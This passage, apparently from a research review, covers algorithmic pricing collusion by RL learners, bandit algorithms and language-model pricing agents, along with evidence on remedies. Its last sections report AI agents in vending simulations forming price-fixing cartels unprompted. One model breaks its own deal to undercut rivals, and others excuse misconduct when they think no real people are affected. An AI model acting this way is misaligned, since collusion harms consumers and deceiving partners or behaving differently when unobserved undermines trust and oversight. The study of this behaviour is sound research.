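The other seller's random pricing is essential too. If that seller always charged 1, the learner would charge slightly less and take every customer. A shop that runs unpredictable sales comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, although few would choose the best probabilities. The theorem also extends to sellers who keep some customers despite charging more than their rival, provided most shoppers respond strongly to price.

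The learner would lower its prices if the other seller did, as sellers do in ordinary competition. It gives up no profit when it follows its rival down, so its response counts as competition rather than punishment under the test Dorner proposed. A critic might still call the response a threat, but that definition would cover every seller who responds to a competitor's prices.

### Whether to call it collusion

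The usual definition of collusion, from the economist Joseph Harrington, requires a reward-punishment scheme. Dropping that requirement would arguably make the term too broad. It would then cover a retailer that updates its prices only on Sundays, or one whose software stopped learning too soon. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Mallesh Pai, one of the economists who studied correlated experiments, says that regulators will find it very hard to object to a price set without a threat or agreement.

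Other researchers dispute this definition. Abada and colleagues, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, argue that the prices, rather than the strategies or learning methods behind them, harm consumers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

These higher prices do harm consumers, but that doesn't mean they have to be called collusion. Brown and MacKay call their mechanisms non-collusive and still treat the higher prices as a problem. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) likewise describes a form of consumer harm, separate from collusion, that arises in competitive markets. Keeping the two separate seems better because they call for different remedies. Better learning by the algorithms would lower the prices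 that Asker and colleagues found, but it could make a reward-punishment scheme more stable.

Even the remedy is unclear for the no-regret result. Aaron Roth, one of the computer scientists who proved it, says he has no answer in an interview quoted in the blog post *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025). Banning no-swap-regret algorithms would make no sense, because prices fall when every seller uses one. High prices arise when the other seller uses a simpler strategy that has regret. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Roth says, and using a poor strategy has never been illegal.

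## Whether the result holds for other algorithms and human rivals

The best-known simulations paired two copies of a slow-learning algorithm that started at the same time, and sceptics doubt that real markets resemble this setup. Later experiments change the learning method, the settings or the opponent, and some replace one algorithm with a person.

### Neural networks in place of the table

A Q-learner's table treats each situation as unrelated to the others. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learned at one pair of prices to similar pairs. Most of the pricing studies use one of two methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) still estimates the long-run value of each price, but it stores past periods and learns from random samples of them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of charging each price and limits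 how much a single update can change it.

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, found high prices with both. They simulated three or five sellers, all using the same method, in 90 runs of 3.65 million periods each. The product cost 1, and the monopoly price was 1.50. Prices ended above the paper's competitive benchmark of 1.01 in every run, and on average they exceeded the monopoly price. They kept rising and falling in a rough cycle.

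The benchmark exaggerates some of these results, because a price of 1.01 is competitive only if the cheapest seller takes every customer. If shoppers instead spread themselves across three sellers all charging 1.01, one seller could earn about thirty times as much by raising its price to 1.55 on its own. The results are more telling in the version of the market where the cheapest seller takes everyone. In the cycle that Schlechtinger and colleagues describe, two sellers charge about 2 and sell nothing, while the third charges about 1.50 and collects the whole monopoly profit. Profits were lower and prices more erratic in this version, but the sellers still weren't competing in the ordinary sense.

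Hiding rivals' prices made little difference, even though the programs could then not respond directly to a rival's price cut. A learned reward-punishment scheme therefore probably doesn't explain those runs.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same two methods. They tested them in the standard duopoly, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, and in two markets with identical products. In each run both sellers used the same method and chose from 15 prices. The table gives the approximate average profit gain over 20 runs.

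| Market | Q-learning with a table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard duopoly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

If the 15 prices run evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest price above cost is 0.07, and two sellers who both charge it have a profit gain of 0.27. The scores of about 0.3 therefore indicate that DQN and PPO priced close to the competitive level in most of these tests. Table-based Q-learning did not in the standard duopoly.

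Deng and colleagues suggest that a table-based learner updates straight after each period, so a run of high prices quickly reinforces itself, while DQN's random sampling breaks up such runs. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025), two DQN sellers with a memory of the last ten periods reached high prices faster than table-based learners did in the same kind of duopoly. Training time may matter too. Deng and colleagues stopped their DQN and PPO runs after 100,000 periods, less than 3% of the time that Schlechtinger and colleagues allowed. Prices had stabilised by then, but they might still have risen later.

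Using a neural network does not by itself cause or prevent high prices. DQN has produced both high and competitive prices, depending on its memory and the market. The evidence for competitive pricing is somewhat stronger for PPO, but it comes largely from one set of short runs.

### Simpler learners that ignore rivals' prices

Many firms might prefer an even simpler method, such as a bandit algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of how well each price does and ignores what rivals charged last period. It has far less to learn than a Q-learner, so it can adapt faster.

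*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that "mean-based" learners end up competing. A learner is mean-based if it almost never picks a price that would have earned clearly less on average over the rounds so far than some other price. Some versions of Exp3, the no-regret algorithm that did well against untrained Q-learners, are mean-based.

The proof works by elimination. Some very high prices earn less than a lower price whatever the rival does, so mean-based sellers eventually stop charging them. Once those prices are gone, the next highest become poor choices too, because they made sense only against a rival charging even more. This continues until only the competitive price, or one right beside it, is left. The proof holds for three common models of demand, and the sellers don't have to start together.

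Experiments extended the result to methods that the proof doesn't cover. Pairs of sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 periods in five different markets. Three methods ended close to the competitive price:

- a faster version of Exp3 that isn't mean-based;
- epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the price with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess at each price's profit from its current beliefs and picks the highest.

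Exp3 took about 50,000 periods in one of these markets, which is nearly six years if prices change hourly or five weeks if they change every minute.

The exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), the method prone to correlated experiments. With two UCB sellers, prices were high on average but fluctuated and differed widely from run to run. Two sellers using different versions of UCB also priced noticeably above the competitive level. In a market of ten sellers using either UCB or Exp3, prices stayed high only if most used UCB.

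In another, less reassuring experiment, a single seller had the market to itself for the first 50,000 periods and learned to charge a high price. When a second seller arrived, prices fell, but they hadn't fully reached the competitive level 200,000 periods later. The first seller had almost stopped trying low prices because they had earned it less while it was alone. With these learners, a staggered start kept prices up for longer than a simultaneous one. The sceptics treat a simultaneous start as helping simulated collusion, which may be true for Q-learners.

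The other experiment used a model of the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products from five firms. Thompson sampling, which had reliably produced competitive prices in the small markets, ended with high prices in about half of the runs. The paper suggests slow convergence as a possible reason. If that's right, the high prices are temporary, but customers would still be paying them after 500,000 periods.

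### When the sellers' settings differ

Two firms that both choose Q-learning may still set it up differently. Grondin and colleagues fixed how quickly one seller's exploration faded and varied the other's. The two sellers then found it hard to reach an outcome in which both earned more than the competitive profit. The seller whose exploration faded more slowly did better, because it could keep adapting after its rival had settled into a fixed pattern.

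Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate instead. When one seller's rate was 0.5 and the other's was 0.01, the faster learner charged less and earned much more. As in the previous result, the seller that could still respond to its rival took advantage of the one that couldn't.

This finding supports collusion less than den Boer and colleagues expected, since they thought that somewhat different settings would give similar results. Customers may not have benefited, though, because Deng and colleagues report only the gap between the two sellers, and both could have been charging more than the competitive price.

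Deng and colleagues trained a PPO seller against a DQN seller in two parallel markets, one designed around each method's way of learning, and copied the programs between them every 1,000 periods. In the market designed around PPO, the PPO seller stayed near the competitive price while the DQN seller's price rose towards the monopoly level. In the market designed around DQN, both sellers ended with similar average prices. Deng and colleagues conclude that mixing methods tends to make high prices less likely, but in the PPO market, customers who preferred the DQN seller's product still paid much more than they would have under competition.

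### Moving a trained program to a new opponent

Calvano and colleagues expect firms to train their programs in simulations, but each program must then set prices in a real market. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) point out in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that earlier studies had tested programs only in the markets where they trained, and so implicitly assumed that the real market would be the same. When Eschenbaum and colleagues moved collusive programs to a different market, the collusion broke down.

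The likely reason is overfitting, meaning the program has learned the habits of one partner. Against a new rival, it soon faces situations it responds to poorly. This would also explain why Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their extra profit when they swapped partners. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* provides more direct evidence. Among the 100 best-performing programs trained for a market with three sellers, about half used punishments lasting more than one period, and 81% of those strategies appeared only once.

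A trained program can also be easy to exploit. Deng and colleagues trained two Q-learners together for a million periods, froze one of them, and set it against an untrained DQN or PPO seller. The frozen program kept charging about 1.80 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO. Its opponents settled at about 1.60, close to the price that maximizes single-round profit against a rival charging that much. They earned more than the monopoly profit per seller, while the frozen program earned roughly what it would have under competition. In the original simulations, a cut to 1.62 started a price war, but here a seller could stay at 1.60 indefinitely, so whatever threat the frozen program had learned didn't deter this opponent.

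Grondin and colleagues saw something similar when they permanently fixed one seller's price just above the competitive level. The trained Q-learner competing with that seller cut its own price too, but not enough, and lost most of its customers.

Freezing the program makes the problem look worse than it would be in practice, since a firm losing most of its sales would presumably retrain it. Calvano and colleagues' programs did recover when they could keep learning, but their new rivals were Q-learners with the same settings, and a firm can't count on facing such a rival.

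Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to sustain collusion when the programs moved away from their training partners. They let the programs see only their own past prices, which forced them to learn simpler patterns that were less specific to the training partner. This worked in some settings, so regulators may not be able to prevent collusion by hiding sellers' prices from each other. But the evidence is mixed. When Deng and colleagues gave Q-learners only their own last one or two prices, the programs priced close to the competitive level, and prices rose only with a longer memory.

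Another reason the method seems unlikely to produce collusion by accident is that the firms have to coordinate parts of the design before training their programs separately. It's hard to see how they would do that without talking to each other or buying from the same supplier.

### Algorithms against people

High prices set by algorithms are a concern only if people would have charged less. Economists have known for decades that people in laboratory markets sometimes collude without communicating, so the competitive price may be the wrong benchmark. Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* puts people and Q-learners in the same market.

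In Werner's experiment, sixty computerised customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Werner recruited 313 participants in 2021. Some only collected the profits that an algorithm earned, while the others played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with different people each time.

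For the mixed markets, Werner chose the program that scored highest in simulations on a measure combining profit and resistance to exploitation. It had finished learning before the experiment began. The table gives average prices across all three games. For algorithm-only markets, the figures are averages of 1,000 simulations.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
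| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms colluded far better than people did. People improved with practice, raising their average price from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, but never came close to the algorithms' 3.97. In 81% of the simulated pairs, the algorithms' strategies also made undercutting unprofitable, so prices weren't high merely because they had got stuck. Replacing just one of the two people with an algorithm made no clear difference.

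With three sellers, the algorithms' advantage disappeared once people had some experience. By the third game, three people averaged 2.40, which was not significantly different from the algorithms' 2.26.

The chosen program's strategy explains most of what happened in the mixed markets. It was a form of Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. The program charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. A person who works this out can cooperate by always charging 4, or exploit the program by alternating between 1 and 3. After a round in which everyone charges 1, the program goes back to 4, and the person takes all sixty customers by charging 3.

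Against one algorithm, cooperating earns 120 a round, while alternating earns 30 and then 180, an average of 105. Against two algorithms, the profit from cooperating is split three ways and falls to 80, while alternating earns 20 and then 180, an average of 100. Adding a seller therefore makes exploiting the algorithms by alternating more profitable than cooperating with them. Participants responded only partly to the change. Werner estimates that in the last game 61% always cooperated with one algorithm and 48% with two, while 29% alternated in both cases.

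Two people facing one algorithm did worst. The algorithm returned to a price of 4 only if both people made the right move in the same round, and most groups never managed this. Prices in these markets were lower than in markets with three people, so the first firm in a three-seller market to adopt such an algorithm could end up worse off.

The comparison favours the algorithms in one respect, because they had far longer to learn. The people had 53 rounds. In the two-seller simulations behind the 3.97, exploration faded so slowly that the programs were still choosing more than a third of their prices at random after 100 million periods. Werner, like Calvano and colleagues, replies that a firm would train its program in a simulation, but that brings back the overfitting problem. One way to address this is to choose programs by how well they do in every situation, including ones they rarely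 encounter. In two-seller markets, all of the 100 best programs had learned the same strategy, which is simple enough for a new rival to work out.

### Learning traders in financial markets

Something similar can happen in securities trading. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. If they trade on it aggressively, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink, so holding back is their equivalent of charging a high price. Reinforcement learners came to hold back without agreeing or communicating, which made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, gives two causes. When prices contain little random noise, the programs use price triggers, a form of reward-punishment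 scheme. When there is a lot of noise, a bias in learning makes them discard strategies too readily, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". A follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds investors who buy because prices have been rising. Speculators that plan ahead can buy together to inflate a bubble, then sell together and profit at those investors' expense.

### Which conditions matter

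The trading result suggests that the dispute over Q-learning may have no single answer, because the same kind of program can collude in a quiet market and merely learn badly in a noisy one. The pricing experiments also suggest that the outcome depends little on whether a method uses a table or a neural network, and more on whether the rival learns in a similar way and whether one seller can still adapt after the other has stopped.

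Using similar algorithms isn't enough to keep prices high, since two copies of Exp3 usually compete. Slow learning isn't necessary for high prices alone, since UCB sellers raised theirs early in training. Joint training matters most when the strategy is complicated. Win-stay, lose-shift worked well enough with new partners that most people facing a single copy cooperated with it, while more elaborate punishments mostly worked only against the opponent they were trained with.

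The number of sellers affects the result in nearly all of this work, although Schlechtinger and colleagues found high prices with five sellers. On this evidence, the market most at risk has two sellers who bought the same learning software and left its settings alone. This is a much narrower concern than algorithmic pricing in general, but the two firms wouldn't have to do anything unusual for it to arise.

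## Whether language-model pricing agents keep prices high

A language-model pricing agent is a large language model instructed in ordinary words to set a seller's prices. It has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so a firm can give it a page of instructions and a list of recent sales and start using it the same day. The objection that Q-learners would need decades of hourly prices to learn therefore doesn't apply to these agents, and some language models settle on a high price within 15 rounds.

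These agents also meet some of the sceptics' other conditions, since they don't need to know how demand depends on price or train against a rival. But although they settle quickly, they don't always price well. In several experiments, language models held prices so high that any one of them could have earned far more by cutting its price, which again raises the question of whether high prices reflect collusion or a failure to learn.

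### GPT-4 in the standard duopoly

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. The competitive price in that duopoly is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They have added to the paper since, most recently in August 2026.

Before each round, an agent reads its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history. The history includes both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the agent writes down its plans and insights to read in the next round. The agents can't send each other messages. Their instructions don't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival is software.

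To choose a model, Fish and colleagues first had each of five candidates set prices as a monopolist. GPT-4 found near-optimal prices within 100 rounds in all three of its runs. None of the other four managed this, and Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs. Newer models have since replaced all five.

Every agent in the duopoly had the same top priority, to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions ended in one of two ways. In the cautious version, agents were told to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the exploratory version, they were encouraged to try risky or aggressive experiments and told that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Each version had 21 runs of 300 rounds. With hourly price changes, one run would take twelve and a half days.

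Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the exploratory wording charged 1.69 on average, 15% above the competitive price. Agents with the cautious wording charged more, and in some runs they charged more than a monopolist would. Their profits came close to the monopoly level.

The exploratory wording seems to have changed what the model paid attention to, since it gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, agents with either wording answered yes all 20 times. A third version included the statement that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which in theory should weaken collusion. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

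Prices also stayed high when demand was random and when the products differed in quality. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the cautious wording on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model and since superseded. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have had a profit gain of 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal, either between runs or within them. GPT-5.2 still set high prices, but its profit gain was smaller than the roughly 0.55 that GPT-4 had achieved with the exploratory wording.

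### How much the fear of price wars explains

Fish and colleagues studied what the agents wrote and how their prices moved together, rather than forcing a price cut and watching the rival's response, as Calvano and colleagues had.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents with the cautious wording. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

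The agents evidently act on their plans, and concern about price wars raises prices. But the test covers a single choice in rounds 2 to 13, before prices had settled, and it also wiped the agent's insights file.

The price data are weaker evidence of punishment than they first appear. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the cautious wording cut its own by about 0.010 in the next round, and one with the exploratory wording by 0.002. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so the effect builds up, but a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower a cautiously worded rival's price by only about 0.02. Against a rival that responds so mildly, a patient seller would gain by undercutting at any shared price above about 1.56, so this response is too weak to sustain near-monopoly prices. An average could hide a much sharper reaction to large cuts, but nobody has shown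 such a reaction in these agents, as experiments with forced price cuts did for Q-learners.

Fish and colleagues' result is solid under the broad definition of collusion they adopt. It is still an open question whether it is collusion in the narrower sense that Calvano and colleagues use.

### Sellers who differ in patience or information

Two firms are unlikely to give their agents identical goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when the agents differ in these ways. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a firm can run on its own machines. Each agent's instructions included a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. The researchers ran each condition ten times, stopping each run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5%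 of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Only one agent sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
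| One agent, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with a competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table uses the one for each number of sellers. Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Four agents were as far above the competitive price as two were, but adding sellers did weaken coordination, since two agents got 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price and four got only 42%. Five agents never met the test for stable prices, so Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final round and put it 3% above the competitive level. It was actually 15% above the competitive price for five sellers,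 so customers were still paying noticeably too much.

Patience has a smaller effect than theory predicts. A seller that ignores the future should always undercut, which would remove the whole price rise, but more than two-fifths of the rise remained. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The short-sighted agent's best price was about 1.55, but charging 1.60 reduced its profit by only 1%. When pricing errors reduce profit so little, prices can stay well above the competitive level even if no seller is deterred from undercutting.

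Information had a larger effect than theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues work out when a high price is sustainable if the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ. With grim trigger, sticking to the high price pays when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ × (C − N))

where D is the profit from cheating for one round, C the profit when both charge the high price, and N the competitive profit. Take the market with only two prices, where D is 0.368, C is 0.338 and N is 0.223. The threshold is 0.21 if the rival always notices and 0.72 if it notices one cut in ten. With δ at 0.95, a rival that noticed 2% of cuts would be deterrent enough.

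Hiding its rival's prices from one seller removed about two-thirds of the price rise, though by this argument it should hardly have mattered. The agents' written reasoning suggests a simpler cause. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then gave up and undercut it at 1.55.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.925. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the average to 2.00. The higher price was too high even for the sellers. If both charged the average price, the drop would raise each seller's profit from 0.24 to 0.33. Differences between sellers can evidently lower prices by correcting an agent's overpricing, as well as by undermining a cartel.

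### Four companies' models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gave every seller the same instructions and information but varied the model. Four sellers shared each market, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model in September 2026 and ran with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee ran every combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured results over the last 50 rounds.

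| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

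The GPT row shows why profit can be a misleading measure. These sellers earned less than they would have by competing, but only because they had drifted to prices that drove customers away.

Gemini raised prices mainly by starting high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices fell over about the first 30 rounds, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing them. Market prices stayed near the level they had reached by then, which was usually higher if Gemini was in the market.

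Lee calls the result collusion, but there is little sign that the agents punish undercutting. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. For Claude agents, the figure was 18%. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, one that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others keep their prices the same. The agents might react more to a cut that deep, since Lee counts undercuts as small as a cent.

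In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices never came down from 3.00. The agents described this as stable cooperation that nobody had a reason to leave, but a seller that cut its price alone to about 1.80 would have earned roughly sixteen times as much. The high prices in those four runs reflect a failure to learn, and they appeared without any training.

Mixing models didn't clearly reduce profits overall. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, but chance could explain the difference. The outcome depended more on which models were present. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek earned more than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek earned less. With this many comparisons, no single pairing's result is firm evidence. Even the low profit in the market with one of each model passes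 only one of Lee's two significance tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Pairing GPT with any other model nearly always kept prices from settling.

The seller that led prices up profited less than those that followed. When Gemini was paired with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek when all four models competed. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given their two prompt wordings, the agent with the cautiously worded prompt also charged more and earned less.

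When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the average price was 1.78, almost as high as with two large models. In the run they describe, the larger model held a steady price until the smaller one followed it, then undercut it slightly, at 1.75 against 1.80. This leader did better than Lee's, which let itself be undercut, possibly because Keppo's agents reasoned at length before every price, while Lee's agents used the lowest reasoning setting and mostly stopped adjusting their prices.

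### What the agent can see

The same model can price high or competitively depending on how the firm sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two set-ups in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. In one, which follows Fish and colleagues, the agent sees all recent prices, including its rival's, and sets a new price each round. In the other, the agent reads only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it sets the probabilities that the software uses to draw prices. The second set-up costs much less because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

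Customers kept 15% of the gains from trade when two agents with the full history competed, and 95% when two agents with summaries competed.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard duopoly and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Asking for odds instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price rise, as did replacing the full history with a summary. With every feature changed, the price was only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

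This helps reconcile the other results. In their main experiments, Fish, Keppo and Lee all gave the agents their rivals' prices round by round, the set-up most likely to keep prices high. The low prices Keppo found under unequal information are also consistent with this. A firm that saves on model calls might unintentionally end up with software that prices more competitively.

However, hiding a rival's price from an agent doesn't reliably lower prices. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with one that read summaries and couldn't see its rival's price. The full-history agent kept returning to high prices. The other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, followed its rival while charging less, and took 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds. The market price averaged 0.26, with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36. When both agents could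 see prices, it averaged 0.356.

Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices either. Three full-history agents kept undercutting each other and resetting, with an average price of 0.26, while four settled at the price ceiling. Each result comes from a single run with Gemini 3 Flash, so it shows that the outcome is possible but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Bichler and colleagues also tested whether a firm would want such an agent. Over 2,000 rounds, the agent that read summaries took 71–72% of the profit against each of four ordinary learning algorithms, including Exp3, which had beaten untrained Q-learners in the sceptics' test. This weakens the objection that no sensible firm would choose software that can raise prices. But the agent won by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting, so customers benefited too. Language-model agents can also lose. A learner that could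 work out what every price would have earned took 71% of the profit against a full-history agent.

### Attempts to bring prices down

If a few words in the instructions can raise prices, changing the wording might also lower them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) first repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. The cautious wording again led to higher prices than the exploratory wording, but prices under the exploratory wording fell slightly below the competitive level. Garra kept the prompts and the market the same, so the obvious difference between the two experiments is the model.

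Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each wording:

| Remedy | Cautious wording | Exploratory wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| A penalty for overpricing | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller pricing at random | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The penalty grows with how far above the competitive price a seller has charged, and for how long. The agents received no information about the rule except their lower profits. The penalty worked better than the warning, but the formula requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which is much harder to determine in a real market than in a simulation. The third seller worked best, although its aim wasn't to undercut anyone. Part of that effect is due to the extra competition from another product.

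Keppo and colleagues found that instructions alone had a much stronger effect. When they told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. Each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit at that price, so no firm would keep the instruction for long. But according to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that banning collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

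These three tests differ in several ways. Garra's warning mentions only monitoring, whereas Keppo's instruction names the behaviour to avoid. In *Institutional AI*, the sellers choose quantities instead of prices and can divide the market between them, so an agent might not identify its behaviour as what the prompt forbids. Telling these explanations apart would require testing one wording across several models and markets.

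### When the agents can write to each other

The agents in the pricing experiments above could influence each other only through their prices. When language models can email each other, some propose fixing prices, which is explicit collusion. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company whose Vending-Bench Arena has several models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, the agents can email, trade and send each other money. They know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are.

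Claude models have differed in their willingness to collude on prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

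In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut made Sol the cheapest seller and reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, TechFeed reports. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but that figure is its average when running a machine alone.

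The vending tests show that some recent models will propose a cartel without anyone suggesting it, but they are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would do so. According to Futurism's headline, the models were ordered to maximise profits at all costs, a blunter instruction than those in the pricing experiments. Some of the models also suspected they were in a simulation, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model can excuse bad behaviour if it thinks no real people are affected. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to all their models in these contests.

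Kühn and Tadelis thought the difficulty of settling on a price would stop algorithms from colluding. Agents that can email each other can agree on a price, but each still has a reason to undercut it. Sol's agreement set a $2.15 floor for the other sellers that Sol could then undercut, and only the threat of retaliation could have made the floor hold.

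## Whether pricing algorithms have raised prices in real markets

Economists have found higher prices after sellers adopted pricing software at German petrol stations, on Amazon and in American apartment buildings. They have also found cases in which the software lowered prices. No study has observed an algorithm learning to collude in a real market. Researchers can see what sellers charge, and sometimes which software they use, but they have to infer what the software was doing.

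### Finding out who uses the software

Firms seldom reveal how they set prices. As Assad, Clark and colleagues explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), this is a key reason the theory of algorithmic collusion went so long without evidence from real markets. Some researchers look for sellers whose prices move as a pricing algorithm would move them, as Chen and colleagues did on Amazon. Others search press releases for customers of pricing software, or get records from a company that sells it.

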